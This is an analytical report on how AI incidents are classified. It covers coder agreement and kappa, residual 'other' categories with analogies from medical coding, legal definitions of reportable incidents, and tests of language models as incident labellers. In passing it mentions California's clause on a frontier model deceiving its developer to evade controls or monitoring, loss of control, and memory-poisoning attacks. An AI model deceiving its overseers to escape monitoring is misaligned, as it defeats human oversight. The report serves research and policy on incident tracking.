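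The rule is clear, but elsewhere in the same paper the researchers list this case as an example of psychological harm. The mistake is easy to make because their psychological category includes self-harm, which ordinarily covers suicide. Not all of the 69 self-harm incidents ended in death, so coders applying the outcome rule would probably move only some of them to the physical category. Moving all 69 would increase that category from 85 incidents to 154.

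Other taxonomies record different parts of the story.

| Taxonomy | What coders record | Does the label show that someone died? |
|---|---|---|
| Child-incident codebook | Physical harm (loss of life), caused by overreliance or misleading design | Yes |
| MIT domain and causal taxonomies | Overreliance and unsafe use; caused by AI, unintentionally, after deployment | No, though separate severity scores can |
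| CSET (not applied to this case) | Tangible harm to health, if coders accept a direct link to the chatbot | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Physical harm (death), sometimes with other harms | Yes |

The CSET entry shows what CSET's rules would imply. Coders can answer "maybe" if the link is unclear, so one might accept the lawsuit's account and answer "yes", while another might answer "maybe" because the boy could have had other difficulties. The taxonomy's AIID version has no category for psychological harm, so months of declining mental health would not clearly fit any category.

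The OECD allows several types of harm per record, but its records of this death list different types. OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) lists physical and psychological harm. The record that groups six articles adds reputational and economic harm. OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026) lists only physical harm. It appears to describe the same death but does not name the boy. AIID names him in two incidents, one of which also lists a teenager from Texas as harmed.

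Better rules would settle most of these differences. Coding by outcome is probably the easiest rule to apply, because people rarely dispute whether someone died. But a teenager who used the same chatbot for the same months and survived would count under psychological harm, so a single product fault would appear in two harm categories. The failure label keeps such cases together. Jiao and colleagues gave it to 146 incidents, 49 of which involved psychological harm.

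The full conversations might show what the chatbot said and when, but not whether it caused the death, because they could not show what would have happened without it. The settlement also makes it unlikely that a court will rule on causation in this case.

### Finding bad boundaries with a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which categories coders mix up. Each row is a category chosen by coder A, each column is one chosen by coder B, and each cell gives the number of incidents with that pair of labels. Agreements lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The table below uses invented data for 200 incidents.

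| Coder A chose ↓ / Coder B chose → | Contextual norms | Governance | Malicious use | Improper use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual norms | **50** | 14 | 1 | 3 | 68 |
| Governance | 12 | **30** | 0 | 2 | 44 |
| Malicious use | 2 | 0 | **46** | 2 | 50 |
| Improper use | 2 | 1 | 13 | **22** | 38 |
| Total | 66 | 45 | 60 | 29 | 200 |

The coders agree on 148 incidents (74%), with a kappa of 0.65. Of the 52 disagreements, 26 are between contextual norms and governance and 15 are between malicious and improper use. These two boundaries account for 79% of the disagreements, so revising the rest of the codebook would achieve little.

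Large categories tend to have more disagreements because they contain more incidents. To allow for this, a researcher can take only the incidents that both coders placed in one of two categories and calculate how often they chose different ones. The coders disagreed on 26 of 106 incidents (25%) for contextual norms versus governance, 15 of 83 (18%) for malicious use versus improper use, and 5 of 77 (6%) for contextual norms versus improper use.

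When the coders disagreed between contextual norms and governance, each chose either category about equally often, which suggests that neither has a clear way to separate them. When they disagreed between malicious and improper use, coder B chose "malicious" in 13 of 15 cases. The coders may each be consistent but require different amounts of evidence before they call something malicious. If so, adding a sentence to the codebook about the evidence needed might be enough to fix the problem.

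To find the cause of a disagreement, which the matrix does not show, the coders need to reread the incidents in the cells with the most disagreements and write down why they chose each label. If they cite different sentences of the codebook, the definitions probably overlap. If they make different guesses about what happened, the incident description is missing a fact. If each accepts that the other's label is also true, the form allows too few labels per incident.

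Jiao and colleagues name the two category boundaries that caused the most disagreement, but they do not publish a matrix showing how often coders chose each pair of categories, so readers cannot tell how many incidents are affected. When coders can assign several labels to one incident, researchers need a separate yes/no table for each category instead of a single matrix.

### Fine and coarse categories

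Merging categories that coders confuse raises agreement. In the invented example, merging contextual norms with governance, and malicious use with improper use, leaves two categories. The coders then agree on 189 of the 200 incidents (94.5%), and kappa rises to 0.89. But they are no better at the original task, and the table can no longer show how many incidents broke a rule or how many were deliberate.

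In the child-incident study, merging contextual norms and governance would put 625 of 1,331 incidents (47%) in one category. It would also hide whether companies are breaking existing rules or only social norms. Policymakers need to know this because a government may need more enforcement in the first case and new rules in the second.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without becoming too coarse to be informative. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* cites a 2011 review of research in other fields, in which Bayerl and Paul found that agreement between coders depends significantly on both the number of categories and the intensity of the coders' training.

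A reasonable compromise is to have coders assign narrow categories but to base the firmest conclusions on the broader groups that contain them. Jiao and colleagues sort their failure modes into four broad groups, and each of the two boundaries with the most disagreement appears to lie within a single group. Confusing malicious with improper use, for example, does not change the total for misuse. Their finding that deployment failures (779 incidents) outnumber failures of the AI model itself (196) is therefore more reliable than their ranking of individual failure modes. It still depends on the boundaries between groups, for which they report no separate agreement figures.

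Narrow labels are worth collecting even when they are not yet reliable enough to publish as counts. Researchers can merge them later, but splitting a broad category means coding the incidents again.

### Where a boundary decides a legal duty

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the outcomes below. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition and give the deadlines for notifying authorities under Article 73.

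| Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies face several of the same boundaries here that trouble coders. A company has to judge whether harm to health was "serious", which means choosing between adjacent severity levels. The clause on fundamental rights doesn't contain that word, so on its face it covers minor infringements even though minor injuries are excluded. The boundary between a rights violation and other kinds of harm can therefore affect what a company reports. A company that regarded the handcuffing of the Baltimore student as an inconvenience with no physical injury might see nothing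 to report, while one that recognised a possible rights infringement would have to consider it under the fundamental rights clause.

The EU definition mainly covers harm that has occurred, so near misses fall outside it. The Article 73 reporting duty applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a separate duty covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A suicide to which a chatbot contributed would seem to meet the definition, because the Act includes indirect causes. Whether the company had to report it would depend on the chatbot's legal class, and the boundaries between those classes are also disputed.

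California's SB 53 is narrower in most respects. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

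The law applies to only a few companies that develop the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A suicide like Setzer's would probably not count as a reportable incident even if a covered company had made the chatbot, because an emotionally harmful conversation is not obviously a loss of control.

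The clause on deception is broader than the EU definition because it requires no injury, though it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. To apply the clause, a developer must decide whether a model's false statement was a deceptive technique or an ordinary error, much as a coder must decide whether harm was intentional. Logs of the model's reasoning and actions might help, but people can interpret the same logs differently, and the developer may have only 15 days to decide.

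New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version set thresholds of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. Coders would have found those thresholds easier to apply because they could count casualties and estimate damage, but the thresholds would have excluded nearly every incident that regulators could learn from before a disaster.

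Disagreement over these boundaries is also less likely to be random than disagreement between researchers, because companies classify their own incidents and a report may bring an investigation. Outsiders have little chance to check those classifications. Mengesha and colleagues note that California and New York do not require public disclosure of reports, and that no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports that different authorities receive. Regulators could test the boundaries by asking two officials to classify a sample of cases independently, including some that companies had decided not to report.

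## What "other" and "unclear" categories conceal

Coders who cannot decide between two categories can often choose a label such as "other" or "unclear". This residual category holds cases that fit nowhere else and cases whose category the coder cannot determine. Charts usually show it last or omit it, but in AI data it can contain a third of the cases. At least four kinds of case can share the label.

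| Why the case is there | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| It is a new kind of case | Sexualised fake images of children, in a taxonomy written with adults in mind | Consider a new category |
| The source gives too little information | A warning that outside software tools raise privacy issues, with no hint of whether anyone would cause them on purpose | Look for a better source, or record "unknown" |
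| It fits several categories | The electricity that AI systems use both before and after release | Allow several labels |
| It is outside the taxonomy's scope | A biased hiring tool, in a list of security flaws in language models | Leave it out of the totals and publish how many such cases there were |

If the total for "other" doubles in a year, that figure alone doesn't show whether AI systems have begun to cause a new kind of harm or news reports have become vaguer.

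### "Not elsewhere classified" and "not otherwise specified"

Hospitals separate the first two reasons when they code diagnoses. They follow CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the rules for the US version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Coders use an "other specified" code, or NEC ("not elsewhere classified"), when the medical record gives details but no code exists for them. They use an "unspecified" code, or NOS ("not otherwise specified"), when the record is too vague for a more precise code.

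Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* gives the example of sepsis caused by an identified organism that has no sepsis code of its own, which coders record as "other specified sepsis". If the doctor wrote only "sepsis", the coder would use an unspecified code, even though a code for the actual cause may well exist.

The ICD has two more rules that AI databases could copy. The entry for an "other specified" code can list conditions that belong there, so users have some idea of what it contains. Coders should rarely record the affected side of the body as "unspecified", but they may do so when, for example, the record does not show the side and they cannot get clarification.

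A condition classified as "other" can later get its own code. Brugada syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder, used to fall under "other specified cardiac arrhythmias" but has its own code in the October 2026 update, according to RapidClaims' *New ICD-10-CM codes for FY2027*. The same list divides one heart-muscle disease into a genetic form, "other" and "unspecified". However, some ICD categories have no "unspecified" code, and there "other specified" can cover both meanings.

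Few AI datasets make the distinction. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which classifies mentions of AI in companies' annual reports, comes close. Its instructions provide an "ambiguous" tag alongside tags for language models, agents and other kinds of AI, so a company that mentions only "AI" doesn't have to be counted as using a particular kind. However, choosing "ambiguous" sets the other tags to zero, which discards any partial clue about the technology.

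### Residuals in AI data

The MIT causal taxonomy has an "other" option for each of its three questions, and each option has more than one meaning.

| Question | Risks coded "other" | What "other" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | 20% | Something other than a human or an AI, or an ambiguous source |
| Was it intentional? | 31% | The source does not specify, or the risk could arise either way |
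| When did it arise? | 25% | The source does not specify, or the risk arises both before and after deployment |

Coders chose "other" for all three questions on 7% of risks. The combinations of answers that Slattery and colleagues publish imply that only about half of the coded risks have a specific answer to every question.

This matters for their finding that intentional and unintentional risks are about equally common, at 34% and 35%. If every "other" risk were intentional, the intentional share would be 65%. That assumption is extreme, but the published totals don't rule out a large imbalance. Some of these risks can also be either intentional or unintentional. For example, an AI system could infringe privacy by design or by accident, so "both" would be a better label for that risk.

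Counting the 135 risks that coders left out for lack of information would raise the unclear share for intent from 31% to about 37%.

The MIT domain taxonomy has no "other" category. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and revised it when risks did not fit. The risks that most often did not fit concerned AI safety failures, security attacks, and competition or weak governance. The categories that now cover these subjects hold about 38% of the classified risks. Some of those risks might have fitted the older taxonomy, but an "other" category would still have hidden many of them.

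Jiao and colleagues did something similar with harms to children. In pilot coding, they found cases that general taxonomies could not describe without losing something important, so they added types such as sexualisation, sexual exploitation and compulsive use. The first two account for 447 of the 1,331 incidents. Coders never used 14 of the codebook's other types of individual harm.

The coders assigned no category for harm to an individual child in 112 incidents (8.4%). Jiao and colleagues explain that the reports did not support one. But 110 of these incidents do have a category for harm to society, so the reports contained some usable information. A few may describe a product that endangered children in general without harming a particular child. The right label for those would be "not applicable", since further reporting would not identify a category.

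The 112 blanks could change the ranking of harms. Harms to dignity and identity lead psychological harms by 66 incidents (475 to 409), so the order would reverse if most of the blanks were psychological. The 8.4% figure also understates how often reports are vague, because the team included only incidents with enough detail to code a harm and a failure.

RiskNet, the news dataset, screens out vague reports on a much larger scale. Its software found about 777,000 reports on AI risks and kept roughly 265,000 that identified an actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. It treated the others as general discussion. In a test, it recognised 147 of the 193 reports that human annotators judged to describe concrete incidents. If that rate holds for the full collection, the software missed about a quarter of such reports, and these don't appear in any "other" category.

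Zhang and colleagues, who built RiskNet, advise users that incidents labelled "other" may point to emerging or poorly captured risks as well as annotation errors. That is good advice, but their eight causal types include no "other", so a coder has to choose one even when a report doesn't mention intent.

The largest residual category is in a study of security incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared OWASP's expert ranking with 6,639 incidents. Three language models had sorted the incidents into 20 types of risk, but marked 2,394 of them (36%) "out of scope".

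Many of the out-of-scope incidents, which make up 36% of the total, are probably ordinary bugs in products whose descriptions mention AI, because the researchers gathered incidents by keyword. Lambros and Wilson describe them as real harms from AI that involve no flaw in a language model, such as face-recognition errors and discriminatory hiring tools, but this is unlikely to be true of most of them. Only 342 of the 6,639 incidents came from AIAAIC, the collection that covers such harms, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities. The 36% therefore reflects the search method more than gaps in the taxonomy.

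New technology can also fill a residual category, even when coders and sources stay the same. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents in "other". Adding categories solves this but makes it harder to compare years. Letting coders add labels as they go, as GMF does, has the same drawback, because older incidents lack the labels added later.

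### Who and what gets left over

*Sorting Things Out*, by the sociologists Bowker and Star (1999), gives the best-known account of residual categories. It examines classifications of disease, nursing work and race, and finds that each has its "others". Bowker and Star sometimes call these "garbage categories", where people put things they don't know what to do with (quoted in Intertwingled's *sorting things out*). In their view, the contents of a residual category depend on what the designers thought worth distinguishing, so studying it is a way to learn about the rest of the scheme and about who had the power to decide what counted as "other".

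They also recommend keeping the coders' views available to later users. In an incident database, the coder could simply add a sentence explaining why no other category fitted.

*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists labels that survey designers use, including "don't know", "refused to answer", "not stated" and "none of the above". They all leave a question without a usable answer, but for different reasons. For example, someone may refuse because they are afraid of the organisation asking, which is useful information in itself.

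Star's main example is AIDS. Doctors in the United States first noticed it among gay men, and one early name was "gay-related immune deficiency". People who caught it from blood transfusions or while working in health care did not match that description, and their cases remained uncategorised for several years. Those cases could have shown that the category was wrong, which is why a few puzzling entries in a residual category can be more informative than hundreds of routine ones elsewhere.

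Star also observes that people tend to use residual categories to set cases aside and get on with their main work, so they seldom examine what is inside. This seems true of AI incident research, where teams publish detailed breakdowns of their named categories and at most one number for the rest.

### Uninformative causes of death

A death certificate should give the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the events leading to death. Some instead give "senility", "cardiac arrest" or "heart failure". These entries are true but nearly useless for prevention, because every heart stops at death and heart failure has many causes. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause around the world, call such entries garbage codes.

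Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of registered deaths given the least specific garbage codes in 2015 ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% across countries. A country near the top of that range could appear to have little heart disease because its doctors rarely recorded it as the cause of death.

The Global Burden of Disease study redistributes deaths recorded under garbage codes. For each code, researchers list the causes that could have been responsible, estimate how likely each one is, and move the deaths to those causes in proportion. For example, if they estimated that coronary disease was behind 60% of deaths recorded as heart failure in some age group, they would move 600 of every 1,000 such deaths to coronary disease and divide the other 400 among the remaining causes.

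The estimates come from several methods. One uses death certificates that list more than one condition. Another compares regions. If those that record more heart failure record correspondingly less coronary disease, doctors are probably using one label for the other. The simplest method assumes that vaguely recorded deaths have the same mix of causes as well-recorded ones.

That last assumption would be risky for AI incidents. Sources may be vague about intent more often for some kinds of risk than for others, so dividing the MIT repository's "other" risks equally between intentional and unintentional could misstate the share of each. A scammer's motive is usually obvious from the scam, while a company's reasons for releasing a faulty product may never become public.

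Redistribution also suits only one of the four kinds of residual case, the kind with too little information. It can move cases only to causes already on the list, so it could not have been used to identify AIDS as a new disease. Applied to OWASP's out-of-scope incidents, it would misclassify bugs in ordinary software as flaws in language models.

### A diagnosis that covered most patients

The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, listed anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa as the two main eating disorders for adults. Doctors gave patients with any other serious eating problem the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified". In 2005 Fairburn and Bohn combined studies of outpatient clinics and found that about 60% of patients had this diagnosis.

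The name was wrong by the ICD's definitions, because doctors often knew a great deal about these patients, and many of them therefore belonged under "not elsewhere classified". Some narrowly missed an existing diagnosis, such as women who met every criterion for anorexia except that they still had periods. Others had a mixture of symptoms. A third group binged repeatedly but without the regular vomiting or fasting that defines bulimia.

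Patients with a residual diagnosis can be as ill as those with a specific one. In a 2007 study of 170 patients with eating disorders, Fairburn and colleagues found that the residual group was about as ill as the group with bulimia and had been ill for about as long. Few patients in the residual group would have qualified for a specific diagnosis under slightly looser criteria.

DSM-IV included provisional criteria for binge-eating disorder in an appendix. These criteria let researchers identify the same kind of patient in different clinics and test treatments for almost two decades before DSM-5 made the disorder a full diagnosis in 2013. DSM-5 also split the rest of the residual category into "other specified" and "unspecified", much as the ICD does.

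The residual category shrank partly because DSM-5 added diagnoses, but also because it loosened the old ones, for instance by dropping the requirement that women with anorexia had stopped having periods. When Ornstein and colleagues applied the proposed criteria to 215 young patients, the share in the residual category fell from 62% to 33%. About half of the fall came from the wider definitions of anorexia and bulimia. Most of the rest came from another new diagnosis, for people who avoid food without worrying about their weight. Binge-eating disorder matters more in adult clinics.

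Adding a new category and loosening existing definitions affect trends differently. A new category taken entirely from the residual doesn't change the counts for existing categories. Looser definitions raise those counts even if nothing has changed among patients. The same would happen in an incident database that widened "discrimination" to reduce its "other" total.

### Forced fits and easy agreement

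Removing "other" would not solve the problem, because coders would then have to assign a specific category to incidents that fit none. Lambros and Wilson's baseline classifier never used "out of scope". They compared its labels with a human reviewer's on 1,200 incidents. The reviewer had labelled about 38% of these, roughly 450, as out of scope, and the baseline put all of them under a specific risk. A newer language model that could use the label recognised about half of them, so providing a residual category doesn't ensure that coders will use it properly.

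The baseline's incident counts were less accurate than its ranking of risks, which still had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from the reviewer's labels. A reader who only wanted to know the most common risk might not be badly misled, but one who wanted the number of incidents would be.

A loosely defined category can also become an unofficial "other". OWASP's candidate category for the use of language models as weapons collected 863 incidents because its definition covers disinformation, fake media and several other kinds of abuse. Readers would see a large and alarming risk, and would learn how varied it was only by reading the definition closely.

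Default rules can also put cases in the wrong category. US hospital coders have long had to record an injury as accidental if the medical record does not give the intent. Miller, Azrael and colleagues checked firearm injuries at three US hospitals in 2022 and found that coders had recorded more than a quarter of assaults as accidents. An AI taxonomy that treated harm as unintentional unless a report stated otherwise would probably lead to similar errors.

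Conversely, a large residual category can make coders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into four equally common categories. They agree on all 60 easy incidents and on half of the 40 hard ones. The project then adds "unclear", and both coders use it for the same 36 hard incidents. On each of the other four, one coder chooses "unclear" and the other chooses a specific category.

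| | Without "unclear" | With "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Incidents given the same specific category by both coders | 80 | 60 |

Kappa rises from below Krippendorff's threshold for firm conclusions to well above it, but the coders now agree on a specific category for 20 fewer incidents. Some of the lost agreements were probably lucky guesses, and marking an incident "unclear" is more honest than guessing. But the higher kappa does not mean that the coders got better at telling the categories apart.

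Researchers should therefore report how many incidents coders labeled "other" or "unclear" alongside the agreement coefficient. They could also calculate agreement only for incidents that at least one coder put in a specific category. In this example, the coders agree on 60 of those 64 incidents. "Other" and "unclear" can also lower agreement if one coder resorts to them sooner than the other on hard cases.

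### How to audit a residual category

An audit should start by sorting the incidents in "other" and "unclear" by the reason they were put there. Coders who choose "other" would also have to choose "new kind", "too little information", "several categories" or "out of scope", and add a sentence of explanation. This takes a few seconds per incident, much less time than working out the reason years later. The reasons also need a reliability check, because one coder may see a new kind of harm where another sees a vague report.

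Two people can draw a random sample of the incidents already labelled "other" or "unclear" and recode it independently, using the original sources. A sample of 100 is enough for a first look, because a kind of case that makes up 3% of these incidents has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The sample gives only a rough estimate of how common each kind is. If 20 of the 100 are a new kind, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. If the recoders can put many of the incidents in existing categories, the original coders may have been hasty or the codebook may be unclear.

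The team should then track each reason over time as a share of all incidents. The overall residual could stay at 20% while cases with too little information fell from 15% to 7% and new kinds of incident rose from 2% to 10%. A chart of only the total would be flat even though the taxonomy was going out of date.

Finally, the database needs a rule for creating categories. If a category is added only once enough similar cases accumulate, rare but important cases can remain in a residual category. Australia and New Zealand's classification of occupations worked roughly this way when Star examined it, with 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for jobs that few people held. Star points out that such a rule would put both the Prime Minister and rare cases of bubonic plague in residual groups.

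The same difficulty arises in AI security. Experts ranked "persistent memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in an AI system's stored memory, fourth among OWASP's 20 candidate risks, but Lambros and Wilson found almost no public incidents of it. A rule based on frequency alone would leave it in "other" until the attacks became common.

A better rule would allow a new category on the basis of either frequency or severity. For example, the team might create one when recoders independently identify ten similar incidents, or a single incident that involves deaths or a new way of losing control of a system. The exact number matters less than setting it in advance, so that nobody can add a category just because a subject is in the news.

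New categories should probably begin as provisional ones, as binge-eating disorder did. OWASP already does this by tracking six candidate risks outside its published ten. New categories should also be based on real cases as far as possible. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) built a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work by sorting scenarios into Li and colleagues' categories where they fit and grouping the rest into new ones. The taxonomy has 15 main categories and 44 subcategories. But the researchers generated 8,356 hypothetical scenarios and drew only 233 from incidents or observed failures, so some of the new categories may describe risks that rarely occur.

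Once a category becomes permanent, coders should recheck the cases in the old residual category and move those that belong in the new one. Otherwise the harm will seem to have begun in the year the category was added to the database. Keeping the original labels alongside the new ones would also let researchers continue the old data series.

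## How language models compare with human coders

Language models now assign the labels in the MIT tracker and the OECD monitor, so anyone who uses those labels depends on how well models classify. On most questions in the published tests, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. EU risk level is the main exception. But most of the tests are small, and some compared models and people on unequal terms.

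### From news reports to a machine-made label

A language model labels an incident based on a prompt, a text that contains the taxonomy, the instructions and the reports of the incident. The prompt serves as a codebook, so rewording it can change the labels even if the model and the incidents stay the same.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the MIT tracker, which sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice. In the first request, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and chose a domain, a subdomain and a cause. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only structured information about them, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.

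This design should keep an article's indignant tone from raising the severity score, but if the first request misses a harm, the second cannot rate it. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision. This helps people find mistakes, although a wrong label can still come with a fluent explanation.

From spot-checks, Mylius estimated that the language model's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for some. Differences were more common for harms that need a qualitative judgement, on which people also tend to disagree, than for harms that coders can count.

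### Eight models and ten incidents

For its 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave ten incidents to eight models. Four came from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B). The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

After coding the incidents independently, the two human reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. The Initiative measured how closely each model matched these labels, using the reviewers' agreement with each other before the discussion as a human baseline.

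| Taxonomy | Results with the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Severity | Several models beat the human baseline, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act risk level | Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2 had negative weighted kappas |
| Cause | All eight models comfortably beat the baseline |
| Domain | Most models were close to the baseline, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
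| Subdomain | Models that fell short did so by about one incident |

With ten incidents, a single rating can make kappa negative. If the consensus puts five incidents in the "high" tier and five in "limited", a model that rates all ten "limited" has a kappa of 0. Changing one of its ratings to "high" lowers kappa to −0.20 if the consensus for that incident is "limited", or raises it to 0.20 if the consensus is "high".

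Four negative results still suggest a real problem with risk level. The Initiative thinks the models had trouble telling the tier definitions apart. The models rated the risk too high in 43% of their errors and too low in 57%.

To fix this, the Initiative had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where their ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The Initiative tested the clarifications separately and then together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. The Initiative concluded that models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and are a viable way to classify incidents on a large scale.

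The pilot does not establish that, partly because the baseline makes the models look better than they are. Mistakes by either reviewer can lower the agreement between them. Their consensus should contain fewer mistakes, so a model's disagreements with it are mostly the model's own mistakes. For example, suppose two reviewers each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of questions. If discussion always leads them to the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time will beat that 68% baseline, although it is less accurate than either reviewer.

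The Initiative could correct this with data it already has, by comparing each model with each reviewer's original answers.

The team also revised and tested the prompts on the same ten incidents. A prompt that leads a model to the right tier half the time has a 17% chance of getting at least seven of the ten right. With six such prompts, the chance that at least one does this is 68% if their results are independent. Prompts that differ by a few sentences give similar results, so luck probably helped less than this. The clarifications may also suit these ten incidents better than the rest of the database, because Opus 4.6 wrote them after seeing what had gone wrong. The Initiative recognises the problem and plans to set aside some human-coded incidents for later tests.

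It also plans a larger study, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page of incident trends, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and an article is forthcoming. This is the same unequal comparison. The page also describes a severity scale with 13 types of harm, whereas the pilot covered ten. On its undated main tracker page, the Initiative says it has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

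### Repeated runs and voting

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually chooses words partly at random, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran each model three times on every incident. Averaged over the five taxonomies, self-consistency among the eight models ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6.

A model can be highly self-consistent without being reliable. For example, a program that labelled every incident "misinformation" would be perfectly self-consistent. Reliability requires agreement between independent coders, and two runs of the same model are not independent, because they share the same training and prompt and will probably misread the same passages. Haiku 4.5 was the least self-consistent model, but it was one of the three that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity.

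Low self-consistency is more informative, because runs that give different answers cannot all be right if the question has only one right answer. If the 69% means that all three of Haiku's runs matched in 69% of cases, at least a tenth of its answers were wrong. Rerunning such a model on a whole database could also change a trend even if the incidents had not changed.

Some teams combine several model runs by majority vote. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, had GPT-4o classify each item three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. They tested their prompt on the MIT AI Risk Repository, which people had already labeled. The model's choice among seven domains matched the human label for 83% of risks.

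Many of the mismatches involved risks that fit two domains. For example, one entry described the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and private data. The model labelled it "misinformation", while the repository's coder chose "discrimination and toxicity". Only one person coded each risk in the repository, so the 83% measures agreement between a model and one person. Two people might not have agreed much more often. In the study of incidents involving children, two trained coders agreed on about 80% of harm categories, although that task was different.

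Rao and colleagues also compared the model's labels with human labels for 50 risks from their own catalogue, which they had extracted from software developers' documentation. The labels matched for 84% of the risks. But when the team reviewed the model's labels for the whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. The reviewers probably accepted some labels that they would not have chosen themselves, as in other projects where people checked existing labels.

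Voting removes occasional mistakes. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 80% of runs, the majority of three runs will be correct 90% of the time. But if something in the report misleads the model in 70% of runs, voting increases the chance of a wrong label to 78%. The final labels will be more stable in both cases.

### Closer to each person than the people were to each other

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed blind comparison on incident data. It covers how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. GPT-5-mini extracted the responses from news articles, then sorted them into 32 types, such as "incident investigation" and "denial and defensive-based actions". Each record could have up to five labels.

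Two annotators independently labelled 300 records. They used the same instructions as the model and saw neither its labels nor each other's.

| Measure | Annotators 1 and 2 | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, all records pooled | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Average Jaccard index per record | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Records with identical sets of labels | 81 | 145 | 165 |
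| Cohen's kappa, all types pooled | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The model may have been more accurate than the annotators. If two people each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the people agree with each other on 68% of questions and the model agrees with each of them on 77%.

The same pattern could appear if the model shared some mistakes with each annotator. The published counts imply that annotator 1 assigned 1,083 labels, the model assigned 1,100, and annotator 2 assigned 1,265. Annotator 2 chose 96% of the labels that the model chose. Much of the disagreement between the annotators therefore came from annotator 2 adding labels that annotator 1 left out, but the counts do not show which annotator was right.

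The annotators also read only the responses that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the news articles, so they could not notice anything it had missed. These short statements probably made the task easier, as GPT-4o's summaries did for the coders of harms in news stories.

Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extraction separately by having a different language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles. It judged 87% to be faithful. Most of the others left out a source's hedging or attribution, for instance by presenting an allegation as a fact, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. To test the whole process, people would need to start from the articles.

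Agreement on labels also does not show that anyone applied the taxonomy correctly. The prompt named the 32 types but left out the paper's rules for choosing between them. Those rules place government fines under legal and regulatory actions, yet one of the paper's worked examples also labels a fine as a financial remedy. The model and the annotators may have agreed on what the names seemed to mean, which could differ from what the researchers intended.

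Agreement was also weak in some categories, which the pooled figures don't show. For "conflict of interest protections", kappa was 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and annotator 1.

Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that this labelling step would have been at least as consistent if the model had replaced either annotator. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that picks out incidents matching a precise question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person, and 0.56 between two people. For harmful chatbot conversations, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. These averages come from only a few pairs of coders.

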